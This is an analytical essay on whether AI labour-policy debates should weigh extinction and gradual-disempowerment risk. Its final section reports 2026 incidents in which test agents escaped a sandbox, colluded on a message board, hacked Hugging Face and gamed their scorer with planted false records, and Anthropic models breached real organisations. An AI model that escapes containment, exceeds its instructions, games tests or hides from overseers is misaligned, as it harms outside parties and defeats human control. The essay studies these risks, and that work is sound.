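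Narayanan and Kapoor expect the problems of a normal technology in a capitalist society to resemble those of earlier technologies, with inequality among the main ones. They think drastic measures against a runaway AI would make these problems much worse. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online law journal, points out that they oppose AI safety laws they see as overly aggressive, but not laws against present harms such as labour displacement. A parliament that followed their advice could therefore regulate AI at work quite heavily without debating catastrophe.

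AI Futures, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes nearly all of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It responds to the charge of incoherence by pointing out that size isn't a single scale either. A long thin snake may be larger or smaller than a person depending on the measure, but a jumbo jet is larger on any sensible measure. Similarly, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, though it leaves open whether anyone can build one.

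AI Futures argues that the boldest users set the pace of AI adoption and cautious ones follow. It and the *Guide* disagree even about how widely doctors use AI. AI Futures cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, while the *Guide* cites a survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point in a year. The figures probably measure different things, since a doctor can ask about a treatment plan without asking for a diagnosis. Neither shows that a hospital has reorganised its work around AI, which is the stage that matters most for employment.

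But slow adoption by hospitals may not protect against catastrophe. AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, and they most want to use it to build the next one. AI Futures expects this to turn into a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years of 2025. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded a related point about deliberate misuse in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but rejects their view of the risks.

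Thompson is being consistent. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so someone can accept the first without the second. If offices change slowly, that matters for jobs, but it isn't a reason to think that people will keep control of AI. That depends on whether control is as easy as Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, relies much more on what AI cannot do. Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or even whether it is possible. He thinks it is many inventions away and that bigger language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses the hope that AI will find the missing inventions by improving itself, saying that futurists have been peddling this idea since the 1960s. The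 idea is that old, but its age doesn't show that it is wrong.

The past year's results make it risky to rely heavily on what AI can't yet do. In the spring of 2026, Tawil's patient camp pointed to two tests on which AI did badly. One was the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that would each take a person several days. In March, the best system matched human work on 4.17 per cent of them. The other, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5 per cent at its launch in March 2026, 30 per cent in July and 63 per cent in September. Tawil also reports that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. If prices followed, a result that costs $900 today would cost about $100 in two years.

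AI has improved less on other measures. Tawil cites preliminary work from MIT in which AI improved steadily across many kinds of task, but the researchers did not expect near-perfect performance until well after 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor found that OpenAI's models from late 2025 were not much more reliable than those from a year and a half earlier. Unreliability slows adoption, because someone may still have to check all the work of a model that is right 99 per cent of the time. It is less reassuring about catastrophe, because a system too unreliable to do the accounts can still do damage.

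These figures count against Newport more than against Narayanan and Kapoor, who say their forecast does not depend on AI progress stalling. They tell readers not to treat a disappointing model as support for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it, which makes the view hard to test with benchmarks. They do say they would be more likely to be wrong if AI could improve itself. Tawil reports that leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have automated almost all of their coding. If they have, they have automated part of the self-improvement process, but another part is deciding what to try next. The claim also comes from the companies themselves.

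*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on LessWrong, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably "closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that this is not the question that matters. It is the question that matters to a committee on wages. If such a committee expects slow change throughout, the remoteness of catastrophe is a good reason to leave it out. Those who accept the warning in *We Must Act Now* cannot use that reason, because they already look ten years ahead to radically more powerful AI, and people who fear catastrophe are concerned with the same ten years.

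### Labour economics has nothing to measure

Labour economists learn by comparison. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen could estimate how young workers in occupations exposed to AI had fared because other young workers were less exposed, and because their payroll records began before ChatGPT's release. Human extinction allows no such comparison, because it has never happened and no one would survive to study it.

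Years without a catastrophe are also very weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the risk of extinction had been 1 per cent a year since ChatGPT appeared about four years ago, the chance of surviving until now would still have been 96 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been 99.6 per cent. Humanity's survival so far fits both levels of risk almost equally well, although one is ten times the other. It is even weaker evidence about future risk if the danger grows as AI becomes more capable.

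*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on assessing AI risk, argues that nobody can list all the possible outcomes of advanced AI. This problem goes beyond what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, in which the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. An economist asked how a minimum wage affects employment, however, can at least say what would count as an answer.

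Experts often guess at the probability of doom, but Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that there is, fortunately, little empirical evidence on which to base these guesses. There is also reason to be suspicious of any fear that nobody can check. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. It cites a ranking from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* that puts "unforeseen" man-made dangers above nuclear war and climate change. One would expect this if many dangers look frightening at first and research then makes some of them look smaller, while those that researchers can't study stay as frightening as they were at the start.

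That is a fair warning against treating a guess of 10 per cent as a survey result. But a fear that research hasn't reduced may also be a fear of something real, and the pattern the essay describes doesn't distinguish such fears from unfounded ones.

The larger weakness of this reason is that economists have very little data on any kind of radically more powerful AI. Fortune (2026) described *We Must Act Now* as an admission that the profession was "flying blind", and Cunningham said in the Stanford release that "we are driving in the fog". *We Must Act Now* did not conclude that policymakers should wait. Korinek argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Anyone who finds this argument convincing about mass unemployment needs a further reason to reject it about loss of control.

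Labour economists have a reason to leave catastrophe out of their debates, though only a partial one. They can study unemployment by starting from what happened to hand-weavers and telephone operators and asking how a faster and wider change would differ. Their theories of demand and wages have also survived at least some tests. They have no comparable cases or theories for extinction, so it would be sensible for them to decline to estimate its probability, just as an expert on factory wages would decline to estimate how likely a chemical plant is to explode. But a town deciding whether to allow the plant would also ask an engineer, and debates about AI and work can likewise draw on experts from other fields.

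Other experts have methods for such questions, though these are less exact than payroll statistics. *Dark Speculation* proposes that analysts repeatedly write plausible catastrophe scenarios in a structured way, then estimate the losses and probability of each. Lohn argues that policymakers can use tools for handling uncertainty that don't require experts to name a probability. Both methods can show which assumptions matter and whether a decision would be the same across a wide range of guesses, though neither can show that a scenario is likely. The lack of data is therefore a good reason for economists to leave extinction out of their models, but a weaker one for parliaments, unions and company boards to leave it out of their decisions, because they can also consult experts who aren't economists.

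### Extinction does not change the ranking of labour policies

A person can believe that the risk is real and still think it irrelevant to labour policy. Ignoring a serious risk is sensible if nothing one is about to decide would affect it. A family choosing between two schools needn't consider the chance of a nuclear war that would destroy both. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it unreasonable either to deny that the risk is worth worrying about or to ignore it even if it is. The second judgement is too hasty because it doesn't allow for such cases.

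Suppose that policy A, say a generous system of wage insurance, is worth 100 if humanity survives, policy B is worth 80, and neither is worth anything if everyone dies. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent under both policies, A has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90 and B has an expected value of 0.9 × 80 = 72. A is still better, and by the same proportion. In general, a risk of *p* multiplies both values by 1 − *p*, and multiplying two numbers by the same positive factor never changes which is larger.

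This may be the best reason for leaving extinction out, because it holds even if Yudkowsky is right about how large the danger is. But it holds only if the choice between A and B doesn't affect that danger. Suppose survival is worth a further 1,000, counting everything people would value in the future apart from this policy. If B also reduces the risk of extinction from 10 to 7 per cent, the ranking of A and B reverses.

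| Case | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival is certain | 100 | 80 |
| 10% risk under both policies | 90 | 72 |
| The same, with survival worth a further 1,000 | 990 | 972 |
| The same, but B cuts the risk to 7% | 990 | 1,004 |

The values in the last row are 0.90 × 1,100 = 990 for A and 0.93 × 1,080 = 1,004.4 for B. The third row shows that the value of survival does not change the order of the policies as long as the risk is the same under both.

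B would still overtake A if it cut the risk by less than three points. A cut of about 1.7 points is enough if survival is valued at 1,000, and less than 0.2 points is enough if it is valued at 10,000. Even a small effect on the danger could therefore outweigh everything else a labour policy does. But nobody can measure an effect of 0.2 points on the probability of human extinction, so an advocate could make almost any policy win by claiming one. A sensible rule would be to leave extinction out until someone can describe how a policy would change the danger. That is hard to do for wage insurance. It is easier for a subsidy that speeds up AI development, and Tawil notes that the United States government is actively trying to accelerate AI.

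A risk of catastrophe can also change the ranking of policies that do not affect that risk, if their benefits arrive at different times, because a yearly risk reduces the value of distant benefits more than that of near ones. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 20 years is about 82 per cent (0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times). Suppose a school reform would bring benefits worth 100 in 20 years, and a programme for workers who lose their jobs this year would bring benefits worth 85 at once. Leaving aside the ordinary preference for having things sooner, the school reform would be the better policy if there were no risk, but the risk reduces its value to 82, which makes the programme for workers better.

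A 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe has about the same effect as adding one percentage point to the rate at which a government discounts future benefits. This matters for education and pensions, but very little for unemployment benefit. With a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the school reform would keep 98 per cent of its value and remain the better choice.

A less obvious exception arises because AI may be most dangerous in the same future in which it takes most of the jobs. For example, there might be two equally likely futures, one in which AI's abilities remain modest and there is no risk of extinction, and another in which AI becomes very powerful and the risk is 20 per cent. Retraining is worth 100 in the modest future but only 20 in the powerful one, where machines soon learn the new skills too. A guaranteed income is worth 50 in the modest future and 75 in the powerful one. If we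 ignore extinction, the guaranteed income is slightly better, with an average of 62.5 against 60. If we include it, the values in the powerful future fall by a fifth, to 16 for retraining and 60 for the income. Retraining then averages 58 and the guaranteed income 55, so retraining becomes the better policy even though neither policy reduces the risk.

The result is uncomfortable, since it implies that a government should prepare a little less for mass unemployment because mass unemployment might come with something worse. But it depends on numbers chosen to be close. When one policy is clearly better in both futures, no risk of this kind can make the other one preferable. Most arguments about labour policy concern the next few years and policies with no plausible effect on whether people keep control of AI, and it is reasonable to leave extinction out of those arguments.

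### The extinction story serves AI companies

James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025), and Branko Marcetic, in *Jacobin* (September 2026), make the more political argument that the story of extinction serves AI companies and hides questions of power. A company that might end the world sounds more important, and perhaps more valuable, than one that sells software for writing emails. People who focus on the threat from a future machine may also spend less time asking who owns the machines now. Some critics add that talk of doom draws attention away from jobs, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

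The companies certainly have an interest in how people see AI, but it is less clear what follows from that. A surgeon who earns money from operations may still be right that a patient needs one. The sensible response is to get a second opinion, not to conclude that the patient is healthy.

Suppose a listener starts with a 10 per cent estimate that the danger is real, and thinks a company would be 80 per cent likely to warn of it whether it was real or not. A warning from the company is then no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. If the company would still be 80 per cent likely to warn of a real danger but only 40 per cent likely to warn of one that wasn't real, the estimate should rise to about 18 per cent. A warning should lower the estimate only if the company is more likely to give one when there is no danger than when there is. This is possible, because companies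 have commercial reasons to play down real dangers, but critics would need to show it.

Concern about AI catastrophe also has origins unrelated to selling AI. Wiener, who had turned down a company that wanted his help with automation, warned about machines escaping control decades before chatbots were on sale. Whether the arguments about misspecified objectives and instrumental goals hold depends on their premises, no matter who repeats them.

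Some critics of the companies think the fear is sincere. Newport considers the possibility that OpenAI wanted an impressive test result before selling shares to the public. But the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he believes that a sincere commitment to futurist ideas explains much of what he regards as their irresponsible behaviour. His example is an experiment in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, but he still wants the authorities to intervene.

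If company interests were enough to exclude a subject, much of the labour debate would be excluded too. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* counts ten people affiliated with Anthropic and six with OpenAI among the signatories of *We Must Act Now*. Buie-Moltz (2026) reports in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* that Korinek, one of the organisers, is on leave from the University of Virginia to run Anthropic's studies of the economics of transformative AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That prediction, though threatening to workers, is close to an advertisement for employers who want to save on wages. These company interests don't show that the economists are wrong about jobs, and a critic who accepts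 that should apply the same standard to extinction.

The complaint about power is stronger than the complaint about motives because it applies even if the danger is real. Measures against catastrophe could concentrate power. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan warn about "extraordinary" interventions, by which they mean measures that restrict activity before any harm has occurred, burden companies for what others might do with their products, or bypass the normal process of making law. An emergency order that let only a few approved companies train advanced models would do all three. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* raises the related worry that heavy regulation leaves the best-connected firms with more power. Many kinds of regulation carry this risk, and it bears more on how a government should act against a catastrophe than on whether it should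 act.

Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, shows how one can raise the question of power without settling whether extinction is likely. Axios reports that after signing *We Must Act Now*, he argued on X that the industry's focus on building AI with human-level general ability amounts to a plan for "displacing humans from meaningful work". He wants to redirect AI towards tools that complement people. He objects to what the companies are trying to build, so the criticism applies even if they succeed and the machines follow instructions exactly.

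## The case that job loss and loss of control are one problem

Some AI researchers go further than Acemoglu and think that displacing people from work could itself lead to an existential catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could slowly lose all real influence over the institutions they live under, even if those institutions adopt AI for good reasons. This could happen without a machine seizing power or anyone giving a ruinous order. If this is right, a committee that discusses only jobs is already discussing loss of control.

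### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Governments and companies serve ordinary people fairly well today, partly because people deliberately control them by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters just as much that these institutions need people. A company needs staff, and customers with wages to spend. A state needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its decisions and soldiers to defend it. A state that treats them badly enough faces strikes, an empty treasury and soldiers who refuse to fire on crowds.

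AI weakens this influence by doing the work instead. Suppose a state gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages today, but in thirty years will get most of it from a few AI companies. A finance minister who can afford either a technical college or a power station for data centres now has a selfish reason to build the college, because skilled workers pay more tax. In thirty years, her successor will have a selfish reason to build the power station. The successor may still choose the college, but only out of conviction or because voters insist on it.

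Institutions can then drift away from what people want. A company that keeps its human managers out of loyalty loses business to one that replaces them. If a website already earns more when its readers are angry, AI can make them angry more efficiently. Kulveit and colleagues expect such problems to spread, because companies with economic power can influence laws and culture in ways that bring them more of it.

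Eventually people lose the means to reverse the drift. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen inside a government once it has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a human can. In the paper's account, officials come to see human deliberation as a slow and expensive bottleneck, so they delegate more decisions to AI. The less people decide, the worse they become at it, until they can no longer contest what the AI decides. They keep their votes and formal authority but no longer hold the actual power.

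*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of regaining it. That would be an existential catastrophe in the usual sense, even if nobody had died and people remained numerous and prosperous throughout. A country that lost its democracy for thirty years and then recovered it would not have suffered such a catastrophe, because the loss was temporary.

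In a deadlier version of the argument, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread AI use to the loss of viable jobs, and then to people being unable to afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If AI raises output to 1,000 and workers receive 90, they are 50 per cent richer, but their share has fallen from 60 per cent to 9, which is relative disempowerment. If they receive only 10, they are much poorer than before even though the economy is ten times larger, which is absolute disempowerment.

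In a sudden takeover, an AI with a harmful goal acts once nobody can stop it, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Grey and Segerie call risks of this kind systemic, because they don't require any single AI system to behave badly. Testing each model for hidden goals would not reveal the problem. The off switch would still work, but a hospital or tax office with no other way of operating could hardly use it.

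### How low wages could fall

Many economists would object that people will always have something worth doing, because of comparative advantage. Under this principle, people and machines together produce the most when each does the work for which it gives up the least other output. Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his economics blog Noahpinion. In an hour, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Moving the computing power from engineering to medicine would make the appointment $800 more valuable but lose $2,000 of engineering. It is therefore better to leave the appointment to the human, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in it.

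*On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone earns. Suppose an AI costs $10 an hour to run and makes 100 units of a product in that time, or ten cents a unit. A person makes 5 units an hour. Her employer could get those 5 units from the AI for 50 cents, so she can earn at most 50 cents an hour. Hiring her at 49 cents would still be worthwhile, but she couldn't live on it. In general, if an AI costs *c* an hour to run and makes *m* units in that hour, a person who makes *h* units an hour can earn at most *c* × *h* / *m*.

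| Case | Cost of an hour of AI | Units the person makes in an hour | Most she can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | $10 | 5 | $0.50 |
| AI becomes ten times cheaper | $1 | 5 | $0.05 |
| Better tools make her ten times as productive | $10 | 50 | $5.00 |
| Computing power becomes scarce | $1,000 | 5 | $50.00 |

The original example assumes that anyone can buy another hour of AI for $10. Smith assumes that computing power is limited, so its users have to outbid one another, as in the last row of the table. Each machine-made unit then costs $10, and a person who makes 5 units an hour can earn $50 if customers will pay $10 for each. The LessWrong post *AGI will not make labor worthless* likewise argues that AGIs would face constraints, as skilled people do. But a commenter there expects robots to do any job for about a twentieth of what a human costs. To compete, a worker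 who now costs $20 an hour would have to accept about $1.

It also matters why AI is scarce. If the shortage is of chips, people can do without them. But if AI companies are short of energy and land, they bid against people who need both, and a wage of $50 may not buy dinner. Smith compares this to the decline of horses. They could still pull things after motor vehicles arrived, but city land had more profitable uses than stables. *On comparative advantage and AGI* reports that the world has about 40 per cent fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe about 90 per cent fewer. Smith doubts that energy will be the only limit, because chip factories keep getting more expensive, but he still wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need.

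The wage example also assumes that people have no tasks to themselves. Some customers will pay extra for a human athlete or companion, and a law could require a human judge. The price of AI doesn't limit what people in those jobs earn. But if ten million people want a million such jobs, most will have to look elsewhere, and the competition will hold down pay for the rest.

Matthew Barnett makes a more formal case for pessimism in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). In his model, output is *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, including AGI, and *K* is capital such as factories and railways. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is *a* × *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ. When *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 going to land, wages fall by about 60 per cent if AGI multiplies the supply of labour by ten and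 nothing else changes. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only about 21 per cent, and a 26 per cent improvement in technology would offset that fall.

Barnett expects better technology to support wages for many years, but he argues that invention will eventually run into physical limits while land and energy remain scarce. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These odds do not come from the model, which shows only that the outcome depends on whether technology and capital keep up with the supply of artificial workers.

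Other recent models also show that labour can lose its share of income without workers becoming poor. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses data from twelve industrialised countries and estimates that further automation would lower labour's share but raise average wages. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation is proportional to how much of the work still needs people multiplied by how productive the rest of the economy is. If the first falls by 90 per cent while the second grows twentyfold, labour income doubles.

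*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, the complete collapse of human economic power, which it defines as the human share of all labour income. But its equations assume that human wages decline exponentially as AGI does more of the work, so the collapse follows from that assumption. The income of AGI workers would also go to their owners, who may be people.

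A well-paid person may still have little bargaining power, so high wages would not refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument. When doctors strike today, no machine can see their patients. If Smith's doctor went on strike, the hospital could move some computing power from engineering to medicine. This would be wasteful, but patients would still get their appointments. Comparative advantage could therefore keep people employed without making anyone depend on them.

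### Unemployment or conflict?

Some people regard technological unemployment as the main danger from AI. They argue that if humans remained competitive at most tasks, AIs would rather trade with them, or even enslave them, than kill them or let them starve. On this view, once human work is worth almost nothing, humans survive only if someone else wants them to.

Others who are just as afraid of AI reply that the danger comes from conflict, not unemployment. AI systems may want the land and resources that people own, and a system with a large enough advantage could take them instead of buying them. Calling this an unemployment problem would mean calling wars and revolutions unemployment problems too, since people have less reason to fight enemies they can trade with profitably. Many retired people are happy without jobs, and people without work could live off their land and shares as long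 as someone enforced their property rights.

The reply is right that losing a job doesn't kill anyone who has another source of income. But it relies on police to enforce property rights, and police facing criminals who use AI will probably need AI themselves. People's property would then be only as safe as that AI was trustworthy. A worker whose skills others need has some protection even when the police are unreliable. Grey and Segerie count mass unemployment among the possible causes of catastrophes from which societies can eventually recover. For unemployment to lead to an existential catastrophe, people would also have to lose the ability to recover.

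In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) argues that people who lost their jobs to AI would probably also lose their other means of getting what they want, such as investing, persuading others, forming alliances and taking part in politics. An AI good enough to make them unemployable would probably outdo them at all of these. If such AIs have agendas of their own, Grace writes, they might win in "a trillion small familiar ways" without setting out to exterminate anyone. She accepts that the two dangers can occur separately. An AI that cared about people could leave them unemployed and safe, while an extremely capable one could kill people who still had jobs.

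Grace's argument depends on AIs having goals their makers didn't want, so it is closer to the familiar case for catastrophe than Kulveit's is. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, one reader objected to replacing the claim that unemployment will cause extinction with the claim that AI will cause it. A second reader thought AI needn't care about human flourishing as long as it obeyed its developer, and worried more about a few developers controlling all AI. In that case, most people could lose their influence to other people rather than to AI.

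Kulveit's scenario of slow decline also requires a period, probably of years, in which AI is good enough to replace most workers but has not already caused a faster disaster. There may not be that much time. In *Technological unemployment AI vs. most important century AI*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky doubts that mass unemployment will come first and stranger dangers much later. He suspects that by the time AI can do everything a low-skilled worker does, it may also be able to do far more alarming things.

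### Would property, votes and helpful AI protect people?

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), calls Kulveit's paper one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is "very far from convinced". He asks when humans were ever in control. He also expects AI to be cheap and its ownership widely spread, with plenty of checks and balances. Cowen points out that an individual is already almost powerless against a society united against him, but that societies rarely unite like that. He sees no reason to expect a critical mass of AIs to unite that way either, especially across borders.

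Kulveit's scenario does not require AIs to collude. Delivery firms replaced horses with vans without conspiring, as each owner compared the costs separately. Employers who compare people with AI in the same way can leave people without bargaining power, even if all companies and countries remain rivals.

Cowen's point about ownership is harder to answer. People who own shares in AI companies could have an income and some influence over the companies without working. But people who live on wages usually own little, and they would have to acquire shares while they still had wages to buy them or political power to demand them. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital will not prevent disempowerment. An owner who can't understand what her company is doing has to trust the AIs that manage it.

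Votes don't depend on work either, so a majority could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, fear that governments will stop caring what such a majority wants. They compare a state funded by AI taxes to one funded by oil, and claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. But their citizens have little say in government, so the two countries are better examples of comfortable disempowerment than of the deadly kind.

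Norway is a more hopeful example because it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that people can keep their power if they already have it when the state stops needing their taxes, which is one reason to act early. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its offices, hospitals and army. A state that could replace all of them with AI would depend on its people far less than any oil state does.

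AI could also help people defend their influence. Because few small investors vote at shareholder meetings, *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes AI representatives that are trained on each investor's preferences and vote on their behalf. They would also explain unexpected decisions and point out proposals that matter to the investor. Investors who never vote would gain influence by delegating, provided the AI represents them faithfully. The argument is weaker for parliaments, where citizens already take part and could lose the habit of checking what their representatives do. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss AI delegates for people, but in a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, both sides would have one, and the landlord could probably afford the better one.

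Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit's scenario shows society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that its feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas people have often noticed what a technology was doing to them and changed course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

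This is a serious weakness in any forecast that treats the drift as automatic. But protest has often worked because protesters could stop production or soldiers refused to shoot, and AI would remove both advantages. During Engel's Pause, which Irwin and colleagues date from 1790 to 1830, real wages stagnated while output per worker rose quickly. Workers eventually found new jobs in the mechanised factories, but they would have been in a much weaker position if the factories had not needed them.

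Opposition is therefore likely to be most effective early, while employers and governments still depend on people. Jedlička expects it to come early, because people react to what they believe a technology will do as well as to what it has done. This doesn't fully reassure him, because he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI exists.

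## How credible are the scenarios? Incidents and forecasts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. Nobody had told them to. Until then, most of the evidence for loss of control consisted of arguments, such as Omohundro's chess robot, and experiments in which researchers had planted the bad behaviour. The break-in is better evidence because nobody staged it, but readers of the same reports disagree about what it means. Beyond such incidents there are only forecasts, and groups of forecasters have given probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of more than 100.

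### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent (an AI model that works through a job by itself) must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of secret text called a flag. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. It had also left off some of the safeguards its public models have, to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved any of 198 of the tasks, and some tasks may have no solution.

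On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave notes in a shared software service, and left one asking for help. Other agents found the note, and within a few hours more than 50 were exchanging messages. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

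The agents began with login details left exposed on the internet, then used previously unknown software flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Inside OpenAI's own network, agents carried on until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to investigate. By then they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

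Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed before the people in charge understood what the board had been for. Wiener's warning about operators who learn of a problem too late applies here, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but for weeks the people who could have given the order didn't know there was a reason to.

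### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to cheat. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that within four hours they had a method of working out the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to get past this check, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it and they could have received full marks by handing in the flags.

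In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60 per cent as mainly focused on the scorer, and roughly 30 per cent as mainly focused on solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and say the two aims were often hard to tell apart. Both count as reward hacking, since both were ways to score well without showing the skill the test was meant to measure.

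The agents understood their instructions, which told them to use one particular flaw and warned that any other route would fail. Many of them wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This bears on the old objection that a clever machine would understand what people meant, since these agents understood and carried on anyway. A few refused, including one that called the hacking "clearly unethical". But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

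Whether the agents had goals of their own is less clear. Some risked failing their own task to get information that would help the others. Others collected passwords and access in case the group could use them, much as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes. In its example, one agent had decided it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Even so, the goals they adopted stayed close to the test. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

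The difference between reward hacking and a goal of the system's own is also smaller than it sounds. OpenAI was testing these models, not training them, so a high score could not have changed them. The models still pursued one for days, against their instructions. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it. This fits the argument that training can produce a goal nobody chose, but it doesn't show how far the goal extends. A system that aimed only to pass its test would have behaved the same way in July as one with a general aim of getting round obstacles, but only the second would have a reason to continue outside the test.

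The investigators could not settle this. OpenAI set the period they examined, and they studied almost nothing outside 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read most of them, and they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of commands, which agents had planted while testing ways to fool the scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents rarely tried to deceive people, but this conclusion rests largely on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

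### Two other reports from 2026

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July, saying its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured, and malicious software one model had published ran on 15 systems.

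If the models thought the three organisations were practice targets, this was a misread order, because the instruction didn't tell them which computers were real. If they knew the organisations were real, they were doing roughly what OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic blamed "recklessness", or a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, which suggests that at least some of the models had reason to know better. That description doesn't require a hidden plan or a goal unrelated to the task.

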